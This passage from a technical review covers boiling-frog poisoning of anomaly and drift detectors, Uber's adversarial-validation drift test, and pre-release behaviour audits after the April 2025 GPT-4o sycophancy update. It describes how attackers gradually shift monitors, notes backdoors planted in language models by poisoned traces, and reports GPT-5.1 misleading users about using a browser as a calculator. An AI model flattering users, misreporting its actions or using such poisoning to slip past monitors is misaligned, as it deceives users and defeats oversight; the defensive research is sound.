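Keeping all past data is a strong defence against large shifts but does little against small ones, which may be all an attacker needs. When Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of attack on web servers, the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's limit.

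Changing which point the detector drops doesn't solve the problem either. One rule drops the old point nearest to the new one, which preserves variety in the window. In simulations, the attacker still moved the mean by a steady amount per point, and with high-dimensional data it moved faster than under the simpler rules. On real web traffic, with a window of 250 points, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them.

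A larger window slows the attacker down. If 1,000 records arrive each day and the attacker supplies all of them, moving the mean by 2r takes two days with a window of 1,000 points and 60 days with a window of 30,000. But the larger window also takes 30 times as long to follow a genuine change. The extra time helps only if someone uses it, for example to compare the current detector with a fixed older copy.

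### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

On a busy website, most new points come from genuine visitors, and these pull the mean back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the points and the mean has moved a distance d from its proper place. With a fixed window, each of the attacker's points moves the mean forward by r/n, and each genuine point moves it back by d/n on average. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)d, so

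d = r · ν/(1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by only about 0.05r, and would need to control two-thirds of the traffic to move it by 2r. The proof assumes that genuine traffic keeps the same average throughout.

For the 20 kinds of web attack, the formula gives a required share of traffic between 5.5% and 15.2%. The highest figure was for an attack on Microsoft's web server software, and in a simulation that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Those shares would be hard to reach on a popular site, but probably not on a small one.

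The limit also depends on the detector continuing to accept genuine points. If the mean moves far enough for the detector to reject some of them, they pull it back less and the attacker can shift it further. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a guard that monitors the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds a threshold, the system restores a safe earlier state and temporarily stops retraining. They found a threshold of 0.5% workable. For an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic, it raises the limit only from 0.053r to 0.058r. The system can hold back new data, for example for a day, to measure the rate before training on them. To measure it properly, the team needs data that it knows to be genuine, which is another use for a trusted reference.

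The attacker's share of traffic can also vary during the day. An attacker who sends 5% of a site's daily traffic may send half of what arrives at four in the morning. If enough points arrive in those hours to replace the window several times, the mean can approach the limit for a 50% share, which is a full radius. The window should therefore cover at least one cycle of busy and quiet periods.

This limit does not apply to every model that retrains. Genuine data pull an average back, but they may not undo what a language model has learned. For backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, and the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived further training on clean data. A language model that continually trains on new text could therefore keep a backdoor long after the poisoned text has left the training window.

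### Poisoning a network monitor week by week

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, gradually poisoned a detector for internet backbone traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions were enough to describe most normal traffic. The detector subtracts the part that these directions explain and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, normally leaves a large remainder.

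PCA models variation in the data, so an attacker can influence it by adding variation. The experiments used traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes, and trained each week's detector on the previous week's traffic. The attacker controlled one node and added fluctuating junk traffic along the route of the planned flood. After retraining, the detector treated large swings on that route as normal.

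With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. The miss rate doubled if the attacker increased average traffic on the route by 4% for a week, and reached 24% with a 10% increase. When the attacker instead spread the poisoning over three weeks and increased the traffic by 5% each week, the next flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. Those increases compound to only about 16%, which a growing network could easily produce by itself. Using more than four directions did not protect the detector.

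A year later, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented a defence that replaced ordinary PCA with a version based on robust statistics, which are methods designed so that a minority of extreme values has little effect. The median is the simplest example. If nine readings are 10 and one is 1,000, the mean is 109 but the median is still 10. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring deviations, so a few large swings count heavily. The robust detector changed much less under poisoning and kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

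An attacker who supplies more than half of the values can move even a robust statistic such as the median as far as they like. Robust statistics also help least when the poisoned values are moderate, and a patient attacker can keep them that way.

### Two studies of the same water plant

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about detectors for industrial plants. They studied an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal sensor readings, it reconstructs similar readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. Only readings that raise no alarm enter the next round of training.

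The data came from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. In a typical attack, a sensor falsely reports a low water level, and the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. Kravchik and Shabtai assumed the attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector. They used two algorithms to search for a series of false readings that would train the detector to accept the attack without causing false alarms on normal data.

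Poisoning could not hide any of the ten recorded attacks at full size. Reduced versions of four attacks went undetected, but one of these needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alarm threshold. Halving the threshold stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical data are hard to fake because the readings depend on one another. For instance, a tank's level has to agree with the flow of water into it. The model was also small, so it was difficult to change its response to the attack without changing its response to normal data.

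The companion study, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai's *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), used data from the same plant and a similar autoencoder, but most of its attacks succeeded. The detector examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings at a time. With the simpler of the two algorithms, six of the seven attacks succeeded at all four lengths, and the seventh only at the shortest. The successful attacks needed 1 to 39 poisoned samples, each a series of readings.

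The number of sensors does not explain why the two studies' results differ. Both modelled the same four signals for two attacks on the same water-level sensor, but poisoning failed in the 2020 study and succeeded in the 2021 study.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies used different kinds of false readings. The 2020 study used the recorded attacks, most of which went far beyond the normal range. In one, the sensor reported 1.81 on a scale where the highest reading in training was 1. The study measured even the reduced versions by how far they went outside that range. For the 2021 study, Kravchik and colleagues had no record of the true readings during the attacks, so they recreated the attacks by altering normal data. They measured an attack's size by its distance from the true reading, and that distance never exceeded the width of the normal range. A false reading could therefore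 be badly wrong and still resemble a normal reading from another time of day.

Tests on artificial signals support this explanation. In the 2021 study, poisoning could hide a false reading that differed from the true one by up to 0.9 if the false reading stayed within the normal range, but only by up to 0.5 if it went above that range. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the detector's output layer made a difference above 0.5 impossible in the second case. The two studies also trained their detectors differently, and neither tested these differences one at a time.

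The 2021 result matters more to someone running a plant. A simple rule that rejects readings outside the normal range would already catch many of the attacks that the 2020 detector resisted. It would not catch a false reading that is within that range but wrong at that moment.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on this dataset they could lower it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Examining longer sequences also helped, and reduced the detector's overall score only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. The third defence ran two detectors side by side, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22, and counted an alarm from either one. On an artificial signal, an attack needed eight poisoned samples against the short detector, five against the long one, and 62 against the pair.

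The attack on the pair still succeeded, so the main benefit is delay. With unlimited time, the algorithms could make the artificial-signal detector accept any attack that its output layer allowed. But many attacks on these signals required several times more poisoned data than original training data. While the attacker is supplying it, the plant may change and make the poison useless, or an operator may notice.

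### A drift detector designed to resist poisoning

The detectors described so far look for attacks, whereas a drift detector decides when a model has become outdated and needs to adapt. Many do this by watching the model's error rate. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that an attacker can exploit this with false data in two ways. The data can imitate drift, so that a sound model adapts to the attacker's records, or contradict a genuine change, so that the model doesn't follow it.

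Their alternative uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data. It reconstructs each new record from this description, including its label, and measures the error:

R = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² ),

where x and y are the record's actual features and label, and x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed ones. The detector averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 records and calculates whether it is rising or falling. It then applies a statistical test of whether the trend in one batch helps to predict the trend in the next. If it does not, the detector reports drift.

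Two additions make the network harder to poison. During training, it reduces the influence of records with unusually large errors, so a few bad records can't change it much. It also has a noise model and a set of switches that turn off inputs that appear corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the drift detector with five existing ones on 12 data streams of one million to 9.6 million records. Six streams were artificial, and the others included particle physics data, laboratory sensor readings and network attacks. In one set of tests, they poisoned the data by changing the labels of 5% to 25% of records at random. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial records, each group forming a consistent but false pattern.

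The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams in both sets of tests. The accuracy of the classifier that relied on it did not fall sharply even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. When the groups were inserted, classifiers that relied on the older detectors eventually did worse than random guessing. This effect is surprisingly large, because 100 groups contain only 25,000 records, or at most 2.5% of a stream.

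It is hard to tell how large the advantage is, because the main measure is inconsistent. Korycki and Krawczyk define the relative loss of robustness as

(M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀,

where M₀ is the performance on clean data and Mₗ the performance at poisoning level l. A lower value should therefore be better, but their tables treat higher values as better. The new detector scores 0.95 on one stream, which by the formula would mean that it lost 95% of its performance. The accuracy graphs support the ranking, but the scores themselves are not a reliable measure of the gap.

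They also tested the two additions separately. Reducing the influence of unusual records helped more against changed labels, and the noise model helped more against false patterns. Without either addition, the network was only slightly better than the older detectors.

These experiments show resistance to bad data more than an ability to recognise an attacker. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish poisoning from noise by intent, yet randomly changed labels are a standard example of noise. The artificial groups are closer to an attack, but nobody adjusted them in response to the detector, as a real attacker might.

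### Whether data can reveal intent

Korycki and Krawczyk assume that natural drift becomes more prominent over time, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. This assumption is often reasonable, but the attacker on the Abilene network produced a change that grew steadily for three weeks. Some natural changes are also brief and unusual, such as the rush of taxi rides near Times Square on New Year's Eve.

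The problem is more general than any one detector. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a change is an attack, after seeing the data, are

P(data | attack)/P(data | natural) × P(attack)/P(natural).

If an attacker sends exactly the kind of records that a natural change would produce, the first fraction equals 1 and the data don't change the odds, so a better algorithm can't help. These detectors are still useful because careless attackers leave evidence, but a negative result can't rule out a careful attacker.

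*A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation* (Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva, 2025) treats both natural drift and attacks as a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, without trying to separate them. Its network intrusion detection system adapts to both within one pipeline. On a widely used set of traffic recorded in 2017, the system scored above 99% on a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

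To guard against poisoning, the system first groups similar records and picks out those that don't fit. It then measures the model's accuracy without each suspicious record, and rejects the record if accuracy improves. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of filter can remove rare but valid records, which is partly why they apply it only to suspicious ones. But a boiling-frog attack would probably get past it. Each poisoned record is chosen to look normal, so the system might never test it. Even if it did, removing a single record would hardly change the accuracy.

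Evidence about intent usually has to come from elsewhere, such as the account that sent the records or a truly independent measurement of the same thing. Kravchik and colleagues note that a plant's backup sensors often share a location, protection and supplier with the main ones, so they guard against faults but not against someone who tampers with both sets.

A team can also test the retrained detector without deciding why the data changed. It can store a fixed set of known attacks and dangerous readings where an attacker can't alter it, and run every new version of the detector on that set before release. If a new version no longer raises an alarm when a false water level would make a tank overflow, the team should reject that version, whether sabotage or an ageing sensor changed the data. This test covers only the dangers the team has thought to include, and the team has to update the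 set when the plant changes.

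## Uber's test for shifted data

Adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new, can reveal a shift before a pipeline trains a model or makes predictions. Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020) tried it at Uber and reported the results in *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*.

Uber's system, MaLTA (Machine Learning based Targeting Automation), builds models that choose which existing users should get a promotion, an advertisement or a message. The models learn from snapshots of users' past behaviour. Different business units calculate many of the features, and the distributions of these features change from one snapshot to the next. A model trained on one snapshot therefore makes predictions about users whose data differ from the data it learned from. Other Uber systems may use those predictions many weeks later,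 with no immediate sign of whether they were right. Teams also retire models and sometimes bring them back.

The usual remedy for shifted data is to retrain a model once its performance has dropped. The winners of AutoML3, a 2018 contest on drifting data, retrained theirs each time the organisers released the correct answers for a batch. Pan and colleagues wanted to correct for the shift before the model made bad predictions.

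### Telling old rows from new

The pipeline labels every old row 0 and every new row 1, mixes them, trains a classifier on some of the rows and tests it on the rest. The test doesn't need the right answers for the new rows. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier scores a random new row above a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly.

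The name "adversarial validation" comes from machine learning competitions, but the idea is older. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) trace it to a 2003 paper by Friedman.

Take a single feature that follows a normal distribution, and suppose its average rises by d standard deviations. The difference between a random new value and a random old value then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

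AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the same formula for medical data. A shift of one standard deviation gives an AUC of about 0.76, and a tenth of a standard deviation gives 0.53.

A test of that one feature would also find the shift. The classifier is more useful when the relationship between features changes. Suppose a targeting model uses each rider's number of short trips and number of long trips, measured in standard deviations from the average. In the old data, riders who take many short trips tend to take few long ones, and the correlation is −0.8. In the new data, the correlation is +0.8. Each feature has the same distribution in both datasets, so testing the features one at a time finds no shift. But the product of the two numbers is usually negative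 in old rows and positive in new ones. If both features are normal, a classifier that scores rows by this product has an AUC of 0.90.

The classifier has to be flexible enough to find such a pattern. Logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, would stay at 0.5. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring tool, warns that tests that check one feature at a time can miss such changes. NannyML, another tool, uses butterfly-shaped data to demonstrate the problem, and it uses a more flexible classifier made of many small decision trees.

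### Three ways to correct for the shift

Pan and colleagues used the classifier to change how they trained the targeting model. In one method, the pipeline removes the features that the classifier relies on most to detect the shift, retrains the classifier, and repeats this until the AUC falls below a chosen limit. It then trains the targeting model on the remaining features.

Another method changes the validation set, the examples that determine when training stops. The classifier estimates the probability that each row is new. The pipeline then validates on old rows whose probabilities match those of the new rows, so the validation score should better predict performance on new data.

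The last method keeps all the old rows but gives each one a weight of

w = p/(1 − p).

A row with p = 0.5 counts once, and a row with p = 0.9 counts nine times. If the estimates of p are right, the weighted old rows have the same distribution of inputs as the new data.

The experiments used seven public datasets from AutoML3 and data on Uber's active riders in the Asia-Pacific region from November 2019 to February 2020. The rider data had 309 features and four snapshots. Pan and colleagues trained on the first snapshot and tested on the other three. All figures in the table are AUCs multiplied by 100. The second column shows how well a classifier separated old rows from new, and the others show how well the final model did its actual task on new data. The last two columns differ in whether the features to drop were picked by a single decision tree or by "boosted trees", a combination of many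 small trees.

| Data | Old against new | No correction | Matched validation rows | Reweighted rows | Features dropped (single tree) | Features dropped (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 49 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| RL | 98 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 52.4 |
| AA | 100 | 70.7 | 68.7 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| B | 98 | 57.1 | 55.2 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 60.1 |
| C | 100 | 67.5 | 65.1 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 69.4 |
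| D | 100 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 65.6 | 62.1 |
| E | 100 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| Uber riders, average of three snapshots | 100 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 64.2 |

Dropping features worked best. With a single tree, it improved the score on all six public datasets that had shifted. On Uber's data, boosted trees did better, raising the average score from 62.0 to 64.2 by removing 28 features. Pan and colleagues report this as a 3.9% increase, but the scores they list show an increase of about 3.6%.

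The method can also make a model's predictions much worse. On the RL dataset, boosted trees reduced the score from 64.1 to 52.4, which is little better than guessing. They probably removed features that the model needed, since a feature can change over time and still be a good predictor. Pan and colleagues suggest that boosted trees did better on Uber's data because they handle missing values well. About 28% of Uber's values were missing, compared with at most 4% in the public datasets. Boosted trees were the best choice for Uber's data but the worst for RL, and a team has to choose a classifier before it has the right answers for the new data.

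The other two methods made the score worse on all six shifted public datasets. Pan and colleagues suspect that noise in the estimates of p caused this. The second column suggests a more basic problem, which is that reweighting relies on very few examples. When a classifier can separate old rows from new almost perfectly, hardly any old rows resemble the new ones. A row with p = 0.9 counts as much as 891 rows with p = 0.01. Matching has another drawback, because it moves the old rows most similar to the new data out of the training set.

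An ordinary release gate could not have identified the best method on Uber's data, because the methods scored almost the same on validation rows from the first snapshot: 69.2 for reweighting and 69.3 for dropping features with boosted trees. On the later snapshots, their scores differed by almost two points.

### Changes that the classifier misses

The paper's title refers to concept drift, but the method mostly detects data drift. Suppose riders with the same history stop responding to a promotion because a competitor has a better one. The inputs haven't changed, so the AUC stays at 0.5 while the targeting model gets worse. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states more generally that a change in the right answers alone can't be detected without those answers. Once the answers arrive, which could take weeks for MaLTA, a team can add them to the data as another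 column, and the classifier can then find the change.

The test is also weak when only a few rows are unusual. Suppose a share e of the new rows are unlike anything in the old data and the rest match it. A perfect classifier would recognise the unusual rows but still have to guess about the others, so

AUC ≤ 0.5 × (1 − e) + 1 × e = 0.5 + e/2.

In the τ-bench experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned traces among about 4,000 clean ones were enough to plant a backdoor. Those traces could raise the AUC to 0.512 at most. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the rows the classifier labels most confidently, which may help here. A reviewer could read the hundred new rows with the highest scores, even if the overall AUC is close to 0.5. But this would only work if the poisoned rows look unusual and there are enough of them for the classifier to learn the difference.

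Ordinary mistakes can go undetected for the same reason. Uber's *D3* (2023) describes an app experiment that changed how fares were logged, leaving one part of the fare missing from 10% of sessions in major US cities. A data scientist noticed after 45 days. If that value had never been missing before and nothing else had changed, the AUC could not have risen above 0.55, but a simple check would have shown the share of missing values jump from 0% to 10%.

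D3 runs simple checks like these on each important column every day, and Uber reports that the average time to detect a fault fell to two days. These checks would miss the flipped correlation between short and long trips, so a team has good reason to use both methods.

### Large samples and false alarms

With enough data, the classifier also detects shifts that don't matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that if nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy on n test rows is approximately normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of 1/(2√n), which is 0.035 for 200 rows and 0.0005 for a million.

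Suppose one normal feature shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, so that the best classifier is right 52% of the time. By their formula, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect this 14% of the time with 200 test rows and 99% of the time with 10,000. With a million rows, even a shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation would put the classifier's accuracy four standard errors above chance. So small a shift would harm few models. The AUC would be only 0.503, so an engineer who checks its size as well as its significance can ignore the alarm.

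Shankar and Parameswaran ran into this problem with their taxi data. They compared rides from January 2020 with week-long windows from February onwards, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, a standard way to compare one feature's distribution in two samples. The differences were significant throughout, even before the tipping model got worse. They then trained a classifier to separate a sample of the training data from a sample of live rides. Its AUC started to rise in late March 2020, when the tipping model's accuracy started to fall.

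Uber's researchers recommend watching how the AUC changes over time rather than reacting to its level. Because training a new classifier for every check takes a lot of computation, they propose updating one classifier continuously and tracking its loss, which falls as old and new data become easier to separate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and one very large shock, the arrival of the pandemic in New York, and ordinary drift would be harder to detect.

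Many tools use a fixed alarm level instead. By default, DataEval raises an alarm if the AUC leaves the range from 0.45 to 0.65. For a single normally distributed feature, 0.65 corresponds to a shift of 0.54 standard deviations, regardless of how that shift affects the model. To avoid false alarms on small datasets, Evidently AI generates 1,000 sets of random scores and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC is higher than the AUCs of 95% of those sets. Even if nothing has changed, about one check in 20 will raise an alarm, or about 18 a year for a daily check.

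Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared five detectors on a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features. To test for false alarms, Singh drew a batch from the same data every day for 30 days, so any alarm was false. For the drift test, Singh gradually raised everyone's age over ten days. The table shows three of the detectors. PSI, the population stability index, divides a feature's values into ranges and compares the share of rows in each.

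| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, 50 rows a day | 100 rows a day | 250 rows a day | Drift days detected, ages raised by 10 years | Ages raised by 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial validation, alarm at AUC 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 46% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 68% | 90% |
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 0.4 | 66% | 84% |

Adversarial validation raised few false alarms but missed most of the drift. The choice of classifier may partly explain this. Ages in this dataset have a standard deviation of about 14 years, so a ten-year shift should allow an AUC of about 0.70, well above the alarm level, but Singh's logistic regression never reached 0.6. Singh also writes that stricter significance thresholds greatly reduced false alarms for the KS test and two other tests, but the detailed results are identical with and without the stricter thresholds, and Singh doesn't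 explain the discrepancy.

The PSI result has a clearer explanation. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that companies' usual alarm levels for PSI have no statistical basis, because the index depends on the sample size and the number of ranges. With ten ranges, 50 new rows and a large reference set, the formula Ba uses gives an average PSI of about 0.18 when nothing has changed. That is just under Singh's alarm level, so with 14 features to check, at least one will exceed it almost every day.

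*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests whether the model's error has risen too far above its original level. A harmless shift should therefore not set off an alarm, however much data there is.

### From an alarm to its cause

An AUC combines all the features into one number, which makes an alarm harder to explain, as NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection* notes. DataEval's *Multi-Variate Domain Classifier* lists as a limitation that the method cannot identify which features drifted. Evidently AI offers a clue by listing the features that the classifier relied on most, an approach that Shankar and Parameswaran also suggest. But this list can mislead, as in the example of short and long trips, where the classifier relies on both features although neither has changed by itself.

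Faults at Uber often start in one city or with a new release, so D3 runs its checks separately by city, and by app version and operating system. This can narrow the search for a fault's source. Smaller groups also produce noisier figures and more false alarms, so Uber set conservative alarm limits and lets users mark false alerts.

Even a correct list of features doesn't explain why they changed, so engineers still need outside information such as error logs. Leest and colleagues found that teams often keep what they know about their data in chat messages or personal notes, where engineers working on other models can't find it.

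Uber has since added more checks before release. *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a system from 2025 that compares live features with the training data and runs new versions of many important models alongside the current ones on the same live inputs. In high-risk cases, an alarm can block a release until someone resolves the problem. The article does not mention adversarial validation by name, but the method is still used elsewhere. For example, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses the AUC of a classifier that separates old data from new as one of its monitors.

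Blocking the release has an advantage over dropping shifted features, the automatic correction that worked best in 2020, because dropping features can hide a fault. If a fault corrupts a column, the pipeline may drop that column, bring the AUC back down and release a model that passes. The fault would remain, and other models might be using the same column. A pipeline that drops features should therefore report them to an engineer.

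## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, and audits of behaviour before release

A model can change for the worse even if its training data are genuine, its code is sound and nobody means harm. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please people at the expense of helping them.

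OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company published the longer account on 2 May.

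### The change in training, and the tests it passed

In the last stage of training, GPT-4o wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The click-based reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

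The update did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including most of those for behaviour, and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other users'. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also used in training. If users tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, training on those clicks makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves its results in the A/B test.

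Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

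The update therefore had good scores, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call". A sycophancy test would have helped, but OpenAI also had no settled way to weigh what the testers had noticed against good scores.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

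Some of these tests appear in later system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes about its models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that could elicit a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

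These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If a similar grader produced the test results, part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. Testing on real traffic doesn't solve this problem if the same grader scores the responses. Independent human ratings would be a better check.

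In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October. OpenAI created a test for this comparison to measure emotional reliance, which its release process had not covered in April.

### Comparing one version with the next

The simplest way to find a change in behaviour is to give both versions the same prompts. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, did this with papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of them worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, from September, accepted 12%. Running each version a second time changed the verdict on only one paper, so random variation can't explain the gap. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews, so neither version matched them.

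The two versions still largely agreed about which papers were better. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. A company that accepts everything above a fixed score could therefore make very different decisions after an update, even if a test of the model's rankings showed fairly little change.

A fixed prompt set reveals only the behaviour its prompts bring out, and it goes out of date because a newer model may have memorised material that was a fair test for an older one. When Guo gave Opus 5.5 the titles of papers from an earlier conference, it named a first author in 27 cases and was correct in all of them.

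The settings used in an audit also affect what it finds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a reasoning model fine-tuned on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to the test questions were no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could release a change that its tests missed.

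Behaviour can change even in a model that its supplier documents as a fixed snapshot. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a change in a Claude model between June and August. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change. Regularly running a few standard questions and recording the dates would help a customer notice such changes.

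For questions with a correct answer, engineers can count "negative flips", which are answers that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

P(new version wrong | old version right).

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates to open models, including five that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8%. On a question from another test, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

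A flip can occur without a serious fault. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found flips in earlier language models after even the slightest changes in training. It is also hard to predict which answers will flip. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, but this sometimes lost as many good new answers as it saved good old ones.

The main drawback of using right-or-wrong test questions to detect sycophancy is that many requests have no single correct answer. *MUSCLE* (2024) makes this point about summaries and other open-ended text. A model can praise a user's bad business plan and still answer every test question correctly.

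A grader, usually another language model, can instead score each answer for a named trait such as flattery. The grader can be imperfect, because if it makes the same mistakes on both versions of the model, they cancel out in the comparison, unless the change is one the grader can't recognise. In the medical advice experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the grader, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. But a grader for one trait doesn't measure the others, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process didn't include one for flattery.

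### Looking for changes that nobody named

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two versions' answers differed on 1,000 real user prompts, without choosing a trait to look for in advance. Their system grouped similar differences, summarised each group, and checked the summaries on 500 other prompts. It found undocumented changes in a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

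The system also recognised a model that the researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. It missed another trained to assume the user was a woman, because that model never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts. Flattery would probably be easier to detect, since it shows up in ordinary answers.

OpenAI now uses real conversations on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last answer and has the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI runs a separate audit to look for new ones. After release, it repeats the measurement on real traffic to check its forecast.

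Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on four releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave a prediction. The new method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the new method's forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

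The method can detect a problem but give a poor estimate of how often it occurs. It would have revealed "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while telling users it was searching, before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between simulated and real tools, which engineers may be able to fix.

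Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can use public ones instead. OpenAI tested this approach with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The error with WildChat is small enough for a rough comparison of two versions.

### Anthropic's test of its own audit

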